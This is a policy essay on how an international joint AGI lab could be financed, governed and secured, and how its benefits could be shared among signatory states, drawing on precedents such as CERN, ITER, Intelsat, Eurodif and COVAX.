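The United Nations takes away a state's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' contributions. A joint lab could not wait that long, because under the equity rule it would be $19 billion short if the United States missed a single quarter's contribution.

Having the other members cover a missing contribution works only when the amount is small. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN waived the second instalment of Ukraine's 2022 contribution, and the members covered the missing 500,000 francs in proportion to their shares. CERN then waived all of Ukraine's 2023 contribution. If the United States stopped paying its $78 billion, the other eight founders would each have to pay about four and a half times their original contribution.

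Late payment does less damage once a site is running. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. A reserve of a few billion dollars, plus money for salaries, could keep the existing machines running during a payment dispute. Construction would still stop, so the lab should suspend a late payer's votes within months.

Parliaments can also change their minds about funding a project. The United States left an early version of ITER in 1999 after Congress refused to keep paying, and rejoined in 2003. Congress then approved less than $11 million of the $160 million requested for 2008. American officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved, so signing a ten-year budget would not guarantee funding for even the second year.

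The World Bank's financing is a partial model for a joint lab. Its members have paid in a small part of the bank's capital and pledged the rest, and the bank borrows against the pledges. A joint lab could borrow its construction money this way and ask parliaments each year only for interest and running costs. Lenders would want to know who repays them if the safety board never lets the lab release a product, so the pledges would have to cover that case explicitly.

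ITER's treaty is a good model for withdrawal rules. No member could leave during the first ten years, the host cannot leave at all, and a member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction costs. Intelsat let members withdraw on three months' notice, which would be too risky for a lab that is still building its data centre.

### Contracts that return home

Governments pay more willingly when the money comes back to their own companies. The European Space Agency tries to give each country's industry contracts in proportion to what the country pays. This keeps small members loyal, but sometimes the agency has to pass over a better supplier.

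CERN, which spent 633 million francs on goods and services in 2025, aims for fair competition and a "better-balanced industrial return". If a country has received less than its share, its companies may match the lowest bid on a supply contract, provided their own bid was within 20% of it. Similarly, Forethought says that in Intelsat's early years, members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if the price and quality were competitive.

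Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of his proposed founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. A strict rule of return would require each member's contribution to be spent in that member's country, so the lab could not use the founders' money to buy the chips it needs most from Taiwan.

### What happened at ITER

When ITER's seven members signed their treaty in November 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and switch the reactor on in 2016. By 2010 they had moved the start to 2019, and by 2016 they had moved it to 2025. In July 2024 ITER announced that research would begin in 2034 and that the reactor would not run on its intended fuel until 2039. The new plan added about €5 billion to an estimate that already exceeded €20 billion.

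Payment in kind caused some of this. Seven national agencies place the contracts, so ITER's director cannot directly order a supplier to change a part. The members also split up some components because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make some of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will hold the hot gas. The first Korean sectors, delivered from 2020, had the wrong dimensions along the edges to be welded. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let the welding begin. ITER's engineers had already started assembling the vessel and later lifted a sector back out for repair.

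Cost-sharing was only one cause of the problems. Nobody had built a machine like this before, the pandemic closed factories, and cooling pipes cracked for reasons unrelated to the treaty. An AI lab would have it easier because it can buy most of its equipment as standard products. But software tuned for Google's chips runs poorly or not at all on Nvidia's, so a training site assembled from whatever chips each member had to spare would waste much of its capacity. The members should pay cash for anything that has to work together, and contribute in kind only things like land, buildings and electricity.

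### Whether states can keep up

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. By July, they planned $720 billion to $745 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The increase of roughly $80 billion equals most of the joint lab's yearly budget.

States are usually slow to agree on large joint projects. Physicists began studying CERN's next large accelerator in 2014, and the member states plan to decide on it in 2028, according to the Dutch physics institute Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*. The accelerator would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, which the five big AI spenders spend in about eight days. ITER's partners were deadlocked for 18 months over whether to build in France or Japan. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will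 be about 12 times as high after two years of negotiation.

Intelsat was set up faster. Its founders signed two years after the American law that started the process, and the first satellite launched eight months later. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and the decision to leave permanent rules for later. Comsat's order for the satellite, placed before the treaty existed, also helped. Governments can also find large sums. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, although a few people can make such decisions there.

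A joint lab of democracies could save time by fixing each member's share of the cost in the treaty and voting only on the total budget. The budget might rise by up to half each year unless the members objected. Larger increases could require the kind of double majority that CERN's Finance Committee needed when it voted on the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), which was a majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions. In a joint lab, that rule would let the United States block an increase but not impose one on the other members.

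Even once the money is available, a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. It could finish a training run in less than half the time that 700,000 of those chips would need. Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A lab that ordered its first building in 2027 would open it in 2029 and start well behind these sites.

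However, the companies may slow their spending. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital than their operations brought in. On 30 October the Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were nervous about this spending. Most of the founding governments can borrow more cheaply than the companies and wait longer for a return, so a joint lab could catch up during a slump, provided its members did not lose confidence too.

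### Paying companies to do the work

Hiring companies, as MacAskill proposes, is the quickest way to catch up. The lab would get experienced teams and working software in its first week, as well as cheaper computing. Matsuoka calculates that a newcomer buying chips in 2026 pays about 3.2 times as much to run a model as a company whose older chips have already paid for themselves.

Renting machines without the staff is expensive. Anthropic leases the Colossus 1 data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, for roughly $1.25 billion a month. At $38 billion a gigawatt, a new site of that size would cost about $11 billion, or nine months' rent. Epoch AI says the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so these figures overstate the cost of renting relative to building. Even so, renting makes sense mainly while the joint lab waits for its own buildings, and few commercial sites could meet SL5 by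 then.

The larger drawback of contracting is that the lab and the contractor would depend on each other. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the lab ownership of the models, but the people who know how to make the next one would still work for the contractor. Only a handful of firms could do the job, and under an exclusive mandate they could not lawfully use their frontier teams for anything else. The contractor would also know much more than the lab about what the work should cost.

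Nobody can quote a fixed price for AGI, so the lab would probably reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. If the fee were 10% of costs, a $100 billion budget would include about $9 billion in profit, and the contractor would earn more by spending more. A fixed yearly fee would remove that incentive. The contractor should receive the full fee even when the safety board rejects its model, provided it reported the model's faults honestly, because a firm paid only for approved models has a reason to hide faults.

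## Distributing the benefits among signatories

Most signatories would put no money into the joint lab but would give up the right to build advanced AI, so the treaty has to specify what they get in return. Hausenloy and colleagues promise every member an equitable share but do not define "equitable". A designer should settle what the lab will share, then who qualifies, and then how to divide it, because a formula for dividing cash would not work for a vaccine recipe.

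Many benefits of AI already reach poorer countries without a treaty. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread through markets from deliberate sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, accept that markets might make deliberate sharing redundant, since prices keep falling and anyone can download models close to the frontier. They add that this may depend on the market staying competitive. An exclusive mandate for the joint lab would end competition at the frontier, so the treaty would have to require the low prices and broad access that companies now offer to win customers.

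### What the lab could share

| Benefit | What it costs to give | What a poor state needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The full amount, every year | An honest treasury, or a way to pay people directly |
| Use of models | Computing time for every query, and some risk of misuse | Electricity, internet, devices, models that work in local languages |
| Finished products, such as medicines | Almost nothing for the recipe, a lot for trials, factories and delivery | Clinics, staff, and manufacturers or money for imports |
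| Computing power | Chips the lab could have used itself | Engineers and data, plus reliable electricity if the chips are local |
| Knowledge and training | Staff time, and secrets nobody can take back | Jobs that keep trained people at home |
| Promises of security | Nothing to make, but freedom of action to keep | A way to tell whether the lab's members are keeping them |

Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government that needs clinics more than AI services can spend it on clinics. But voters in rich countries dislike sending money abroad. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

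Access to the models is cheaper to provide, though still expensive for the people who need it most. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, so a year's subscription took at least a fifth of the average yearly income in a low-income country. A software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, so providing the same amount free to a million people would have cost $216 million a year at list prices. Prices have fallen since, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet. One study found that 47% of city residents in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with only 12% of people in the countryside, so free access on its own would mostly help people in cities.

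The lab could charge rich countries more than poor ones, as Netflix and Microsoft do. It could also work through local businesses and charities, as Ho and colleagues suggested for a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would supply AI to people companies neglect. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests limiting misuse by sharing narrow models, or general ones that are one to three generations old, and monitoring how people use them. Customers could still use the models' answers to train imitations.

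Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC's first products would be scientific discoveries, which it could share with one more country at little or no cost. Providing a treatment based on a discovery costs more. COVAX, the international scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, also provided nearly $2 billion to help them deliver and administer the vaccines, according to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run it. That is about a dollar for every dose it supplied. A lab that discovers a cancer drug will need a budget for trials and delivery, or the drug will reach only the countries that can pay for both.

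Computing power would help countries that now have to rent it from abroad. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI use, calls these countries the "Compute South". Remote access is safer than sending chips, because the lab can see what users run and cut them off. Either way, computing power is of limited use to a country without engineers. Engineers may also leave after they are trained. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A joint lab could make this worse by hiring the best of them.

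Promises of security might include help against cyberattacks, or a commitment not to use AI against a state's sovereignty. Justen separates benefits like these from power, which would change the balance between giver and receiver. Examples of power are model weights and a veto over a model's release. A state with a serious AI programme may refuse to give it up for benefits alone.

### Members and states in good standing

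MAGIC would share its benefits only with signatories, whereas MacAskill's plan for Forethought also gives benefits to non-members in good standing. These states must verifiably keep to the plan's compute limit and not commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, they get cheap but restricted use of the project's released models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and of "newly-valuable resources", and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other states from AI-related trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar penalty, under which states that want a safety certificate must restrict their trade in AI products with states that lack one.

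Members would receive all of this, plus votes, profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips. The draft treaty counts Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as a frontier chip. A non-member that couldn't buy such chips would struggle to run a modern AI data centre, even for its hospitals, and would depend on access that members could switch off. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to put pressure on weaker ones. They also point out that a country that has planned around a benefit may be worse off when the benefit stops than if it had never received it.

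The members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a state is in good standing. Under the draft treaty's voting rule, the United States could win that vote alone until other countries bought enough equity. It could therefore cut off a country's benefits for "aggressive action", a term the draft doesn't define. An independent panel should have to find a specific violation before a state loses its benefits. The state's payments could be held in a separate account while the panel investigates, and deliveries of medicine should continue whatever the panel finds.

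### Sharing because it is fair, and paying states not to race

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their arguments is based on human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, and some technologies are the best practical way to provide food, health or education. They concede that this argument loses its force once people have met their basic needs. Their other arguments still apply beyond that point, because they rest on the ideas that nobody chooses the country they are born in and that every invention builds on knowledge people all over the world have accumulated over centuries.

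The other reason is self-interest. A state may race to build AI because it fears getting nothing if someone else wins. If it can count on a share of the benefits, it has less to lose by not winning, and it may prefer that share to a dangerous race. Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because it may bring a lagging state close enough to the lead that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

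A single formula for dividing the money can hardly both be fair and compensate states for not racing to build frontier AI. A fair division would give most of the money to countries too poor to build it, while compensation for not racing would go mainly to rich or powerful states that could.

### Dividing the money

MacAskill would divide the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing half equally and half by population. Members also receive the benefits of good standing, so they would share in this 10% too. If the project distributed $1 trillion in profit and 190 states with 8.2 billion people qualified, the payment would be:

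payment to a state = $50 billion ÷ 190 + $50 billion × (its population ÷ 8.2 billion)

This comes to $263 million per state plus $6.10 per person. The $100 billion total would be roughly half of what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. The table shows how the same $100 billion would be paid out under five rules, in millions of dollars. The need-based rule pays according to how many people live in extreme poverty. Dennis and colleagues put the world total at nearly 700 million, and about 80 million of them live in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The contribution-based rule uses Germany's share of the bill, which is 5.4% if founders pay according to their equity and the eight smaller ones divide their part by GDP.

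| Rule | Tuvalu (10,000 people) | DR Congo (110 million) | Germany (84 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's formula | 263 | 934 | 775 |
| Equal shares | 526 | 526 | 526 |
| Population | 0.1 | 1,341 | 1,024 |
| Need | Near 0 | 11,400 | Near 0 |
| Contribution | 0 | 0 | 5,400 |

MacAskill's formula gives Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, about $26,000 per person, which adds up to around four times its yearly GDP. A German gets $9.20 and a Congolese citizen $8.50, because Germany divides its equal share among fewer people.

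Equal shares reflect the idea that states are equal in law. They also make some practical sense, because a single state outside the ban could host a forbidden data centre. But Tuvalu, which could not power such a site, would get the same as India, with 1.46 billion people. Equal shares also give each state a small motive to have others expelled. If 20 of the 190 states lost their good standing, the equal part of each remaining state's payment under MacAskill's formula would rise from $263 million to $294 million. Putting forfeited money into a common health fund would remove that motive.

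Dividing the benefits by population treats people, rather than states, as equals, which fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim best. Its weakness is that a German and a Congolese person would each get $12, though the money would matter far more to the Congolese person. COVAX faced this objection when it promised each country enough vaccine for 20% of its people. *The Politics of Covid-19 Vaccine Distribution and Recognition* argues that dividing by population ignored how urgently each country needed help.

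Distributing the money by need would put it where it does the most good, at about $143 for each person in extreme poverty. But most countries would receive little or nothing, so they might not sign. The rule could also reward a government whose own policies keep people poor, unless the lab paid those people directly.

Investors expect benefits to be divided by contribution, but that leaves out everyone who could not afford to invest. Poorer states could reply that they have contributed too, because companies trained their models on text and data from all over the world. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 sets up a similar exchange, in which a country that allows access to the genetic resources of its plants, animals and microbes can demand a share of what companies earn from them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the protocol can crudely be viewed as a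 "payment for genetic resources" deal. The protocol works badly when nobody can trace a product to its source. Companies can often use genetic sequences from public databases without a deal with the country of origin, and the fund that governments launched in 2025 to collect money from these companies relies on voluntary payments. Tracing a model's answer back to one country's texts would be even harder.

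Dividing benefits by exposure to risk has intuitive appeal, since people everywhere would suffer if advanced AI went wrong. If the risk is a worldwide catastrophe, everyone is exposed, so benefits would in effect be divided by population. If the risk is unemployment, rich countries might claim more, because the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. Poor countries could answer that cheap labour is their main advantage in trade, and that they have less money to support people who lose their jobs. No accepted measure of exposure would settle the argument.

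A better formula would still divide half the money by population, as MacAskill proposes, but divide most of the other half by need. Each state could also receive $20 million for the cost of enforcing the ban, which would take $3.8 billion in total. Congo would then receive about $6 billion, Germany $0.5 billion and Tuvalu $20 million.

None of these formulas would persuade a rich state to stop racing. The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, would get $330 million a year under MacAskill's formula, a tiny fraction of the $148 billion it has reportedly put into AI. Such a state would want chips, access to the best models or a say in decisions, and would have to negotiate for these separately. Justen warns that a state expecting payment for slowing down might speed up first to get more. To discourage this, the treaty could base any extra benefits on each state's AI industry as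 it stood before talks began.

How much is shared matters as much as how it is divided. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. In the paper's example, a company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would give away $488 billion.

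In today's economy of about $120 trillion, the Windfall Clause would pay out $8.8 billion on a profit of $1 trillion, compared with $100 billion under MacAskill's rule. The Windfall Clause would pay more once profit exceeded about $2.3 trillion. A joint lab could pay whichever was higher, which would give poor states something early on and a larger share of profit if AI came to dominate the economy.

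### Why a powerful lab might stop paying

States have to agree on the shares before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first, because a country that has already won gains nothing by sharing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it got there first, since a guaranteed 20% of the future is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it.

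The Windfall Clause's figures show how sharply the temptation to break the promise would grow. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance that a company would one day owe $488 billion a year forever, and calculated that the promise would cost it $649 million in today's terms. Once the payments began, they would be worth $4.9 trillion at the paper's 10% discount rate, so the company would gain about 7,500 times as much by escaping them. OpenAI has already gone back on a similar commitment. It capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap in 2025 while restructuring to attract investment.

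States have the same problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they have overwhelming power. For the United States, promising to share profits is a smaller commitment than promising to spare its enemies, but both promises become easier to break as its power grows.

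### What happened to Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif was a uranium enrichment company that five countries founded in 1973. France ran the plant, and its foreign partners were to receive fuel without access to the technology, much as signatories would receive a joint lab's products without its model weights. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that the shah lent France $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

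Iran itself cancelled the agreement and stopped paying after its revolution in 1979, the year the plant opened, because Ayatollah Khomeini was initially not interested in nuclear power. The two sides then argued for more than a decade. French companies tried to seize the loan repayments that France owed Iran, in the case reported as *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021).

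By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* describes newspaper reports that Iran's foreign minister asked for it at the last moment. France answered that the contract had expired in 1990, and Western countries had already imposed sanctions. In the final settlement Iran got back $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this was worth less than 60% of the original loan in real terms.

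Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif, although it still had an indirect stake in the company. According to an old report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran held 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif, or 10% of Eurodif in all.

Eurodif shows that owning shares doesn't guarantee delivery when the host government objects. It doesn't prove that suppliers cheat, since Iran broke the deal first. Iran has used the episode to argue that it must enrich its own uranium, and a joint lab that cut off a signatory could expect the same reaction. The treaty should specify what a state keeps if it withdraws, what it can reclaim if a later government rejoins, and whether sanctions can stop a delivery it has already paid for.

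### COVAX's late deliveries

COVAX had goodwill, and 190 economies had signed up by the end of 2020. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. African countries did worse at first, receiving 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they expected in the first half of 2021, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. By December, low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses given worldwide, less than 1%.

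COVAX began without cash reserves, so it could not sign contracts with vaccine manufacturers as early as rich governments did, and those governments took most of the early supply. Then India banned exports by COVAX's main supplier, and COVAX cut its target for the year from two billion doses to 930 million, according to Health Policy Watch (2022).

By the end of 2023, COVAX had supplied nearly two billion COVID-19 vaccine doses, and Gavi credits it with helping to prevent at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Two-dose coverage in those countries reached 57%, against a world average of 67%. But the doses arrived two years late, when many mattered less. A joint lab's treaty should therefore set a deadline for delivering benefits, give the lab money to deliver them from the start, and require anything essential to be produced in more than one country, so that one export ban can't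 stop the supply.

### MAGIC's mistake about medicines

In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues offer the TRIPS agreement, a 1995 treaty on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing benefits. They write that it allowed developing countries to obtain and produce lifesaving medicines invented in richer ones. Its effect was closer to the opposite, because it requires members of the World Trade Organization to grant 20-year patents on medicines, which many developing countries had not done before. The 2002 article they cite is largely about poor countries' struggle to get around those patents.

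TRIPS lets a government license a patented drug to another manufacturer without the owner's consent, and a 2001 declaration confirmed this right. But countries with no drug industry could not easily import the copies. The WTO created a special export procedure for them in 2003, and countries have completed only one order under it, for Canadian HIV drugs that reached Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. An Indian company brought the price of HIV treatment down from more than $10,000 a year to $350 in 2001, when India did not yet grant patents on medicines.

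The same argument arose during the pandemic. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked for a waiver of intellectual property rules on Covid-19 products, and more than 100 countries eventually supported them, according to *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*. Governments agreed to a much narrower waiver in June 2022.

Signatories should automatically have a free licence to make the joint lab's medicines and other safe products from the day the lab approves them, without having to ask for an exception. MacAskill's draft would let members transfer the lab's patents to private companies by a two-thirds vote, so the treaty should attach these licences permanently to any patent the lab sells.

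### Ways to bind the lab

Escrow means handing something valuable to an independent party, who returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The members could deposit two years of payments, or $200 billion in the example above. Patell and Guest see difficulties with using escrow to check a very powerful state. If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. A deposit large enough to deter the state may be more than it will agree to, and it might take the money back by force.

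Their answer to the first difficulty is to use chips instead of money. The United States could keep chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it honours the agreement. MacAskill's plan already puts half of the computing power outside the United States, so the treaty could allow a host to switch off some of those chips if an arbitration panel found that the lab had missed its payments. The host would have to be a country that gains nothing from the default, which rules out any founder that holds equity, because it would save money if the lab stopped paying the poor.

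If payments to signatories are automatic, no one has to decide each year whether to make them. Customers could pay a bank in a third country, which would send the signatories their share and the lab the rest. The share should be a percentage of revenue rather than profit, because a lab can lower its reported profit by inflating its costs. If the lab took in $3 trillion and reported $1 trillion in profit, a payment of $100 billion would be 10% of profit or about 3.3% of revenue. If contractors then charged the lab an extra $500 billion, a payment based on profit would fall by half, but one based on revenue would stay the same. Work the lab does for its own members would also have to be paid for at a set price. Otherwise, members could take their benefits as free services that never appear in the accounts.

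Equity gives poorer states a lasting claim that grows in value with the lab. An independent trustee should hold the shares, since a government in debt might sell them before they are worth much. Shares pay nothing unless the company declares a dividend. MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves dividends out, so the United States could use its 52% to reinvest all the profits, and the other owners would receive no income from their 48%. The treaty could prevent this by setting a minimum payout that only a two-thirds vote of the founders could suspend.

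These devices are strongest in the lab's early years, when its members still need other countries' chips, money and consent. A state that doubts the devices will last should ask for power lines and clinics first, because nobody can switch those off from abroad. Setting aside 5% of a $100 billion annual budget would provide $5 billion a year for such projects before the lab had sold anything.

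## Choosing when the requirements conflict

The joint lab's promises of security and shared benefits can conflict. Every state that receives something from the lab is another possible source of leaks, and precautions against leaks delay or reduce what members receive. The treaty should specify in advance which requirement takes priority, because members will argue for whatever suits them once they have an actual model to decide about.

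### Which members get into the research

The ban works best if every state joins, but the research is most secure if few do. If each government with access to the lab's training methods had a 1% chance of leaking them each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 9% with MacAskill's nine founders, 45% with 60 governments and 85% with 190.

Hausenloy and colleagues want many states to join the ban but only a small group to take part in the most advanced research. The lab would choose researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, international representation. They expect excluded states to join anyway, for the economic benefits and a safer world. But they also say that states otherwise left out of the race could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", which a state will struggle to do if its scientists never see the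 research.

Rich states would probably resist being excluded. After the American order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, the European Commission objected, as reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). By December, European countries had agreed to set up their own frontier lab, partly to rely less on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Those countries had no treaty and got no compensation, so MAGIC's members would have less to complain about. Still, Europe responded by planning a lab of its own, which the ban would forbid.

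Ranking countries causes resentment too. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips, with light restrictions on close allies and heavy ones on rivals. The middle tier included India, Switzerland and MAGIC's suggested host, Singapore. The government withdrew the rule that May, just before it was due to take effect, partly because it would have damaged relations with countries in the middle tier, according to Mondaq's *Reversal of certain artificial intelligence export control rules*.

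Poorer states have fewer scientists to place in the lab and may care more about its products. But they could join a rival organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) studies a body China has proposed, which would require little of its members and offer them access and development. The paper contrasts this with clubs of like-minded states, which stay small so that they can agree on more. MAGIC needs a wide membership like WAICO's for its ban and the trust of a small club for its research.

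China is the hardest case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has far more military use than the physics at CERN. If that is right, the lab would have to exclude China from the research, even though China is the outside state best able to build a rival lab.

A scheme of tiers could give excluded members more than products:

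| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get | Likely leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research | Individually vetted staff from any member | Training methods and experiments | The method behind the next model |
| Inspection | Inspectors from every region, including states with no staff in the lab | Safety cases, incident reports, computing records | What the models can do and how they fail |
| Supervised use | Hospitals, universities and agencies that pass a security audit | Remote use of approved models | Answers that help train a copy |
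| Products | All signatories and states in good standing | Medicines, published findings, narrow tools | Very little |

The tiers should apply to people and institutions, so that no country is formally second-class and a university can move up by improving its security. Inspection matters most to a wary state, because the state can check for weapons work without learning how to train a model. The scheme won't satisfy a government that wants equal capability. China might accept inspection for a while, but probably not as a permanent substitute for its own frontier AI.

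### One secure site or several labs

Secrecy also hurts the research, because scientists in separate compartments cannot easily catch one another's mistakes. In MAGIC's fallback network of fewer than ten labs, each lab would set its own scientific direction. Hausenloy and colleagues add that researchers could work remotely instead of moving. Remote work doesn't suit a lab that aims for SL5 and requires anyone who handles the weights to work in a guarded room, though it was reasonable for an ordinary software company in 2023.

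A network is attractive because its labs can try different ideas. If each of nine labs had an independent 20% chance of finding a workable safer design, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. In practice the labs would share many assumptions, which would lower that chance. They would also split one budget, so a training run that took six weeks on all the network's chips would take about a year at one lab with a ninth of them.

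Using nine sites would also weaken security. If thieves had a 3% chance a year of succeeding at any one site, nine sites holding frontier models would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft to 24%. Nine labs in nine countries might also gradually become national labs that compete to publish first. A government that left the treaty would have a trained team in its own country.

Some people want to spread AI development further for a different reason, which is to divide power. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). MAGIC's network would do little to divide power, because all the labs would still answer to one organisation.

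A better compromise is one main site that trains and holds the frontier models, plus four or five outer labs that never receive the models' weights. The outer labs could work on theory, tests and safer designs in small models, and book time at the main site when an idea needs a large experiment. If 10% of the main site's computing power were reserved for them, they could use the equivalent of the whole site for nine days a quarter. The main site would also need a rival team whose only job is to find faults in the safety cases.

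Outside scrutiny is harder to preserve. The lab could publish each safety case with the dangerous details removed, and let independent reviewers who had read the full version state publicly whether the missing parts changed their conclusions. But nobody outside could repeat the experiments, so if everyone with clearance made the same mistake, it might go unnoticed.

### What waiting costs

MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not prove its models safe, and people who might have benefited would die in the meantime. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

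(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk below 97% passes this test. If the gain were only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

The formula compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he assumes researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. MAGIC would do most of its waiting before building. Pausing after building has a serious drawback for a joint lab, because during the pause the lab would hold the most valuable thing anyone could steal or seize.

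Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, and that Bostrom doesn't ask whether they agree to the gamble. Haggstrom would want consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations for later work, but including them could reverse his conclusion. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual argument for delay, in which the loss to people alive now is negligible compared with the value of avoiding extinction.

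Both objections are good reasons not to base policy on Bostrom's figures. The figures are still a fair guide to the pressure on the lab, because governments answer to living people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch, so the poorest signatories may be the least willing to wait.

Delaying the lab's first medicines would lead to far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. If the lab's drugs eventually prevented 1% of deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths.

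A member also has to decide whether the lab's benefits are worth waiting for. Suppose a state gives up $5 billion a year by obeying the ban and expects $10 billion a year from the lab. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the cost is $50 billion, and the present value of the benefits is $100 billion if they start at once. A delay of a little over seven years halves the value of the benefits, so if the delay is any longer, the state does better by leaving. If the benefits began only in 2040, they would be worth about $29 billion today.

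MAGIC's plan to start with narrow scientific models would shorten the wait, and the clinics and power lines in the early budget would give members some benefits in the meantime. The treaty should promise dates for reviewing a model, but not for releasing it. Bostrom's model of safety testing supports this, because a rule that responds to test results does better in it than a fixed launch date. But the tests in his model are so crude that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass three in a row about half the time, so a short run of passes should not be enough for release.

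None of this would stop a large state from leaving if it believed it could build AGI alone. If it left, the monopoly would end, whereas most small states that left could only stop cooperating with inspectors.

### Copying a model through its answers

Another danger is that members who do get access could distill the model, training a weaker "student" model on the strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. Sealed racks like Urenco's black boxes would hide the model's weights but not its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese university team that took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the student still needs computing power, but distillation can transfer selected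 skills cheaply.

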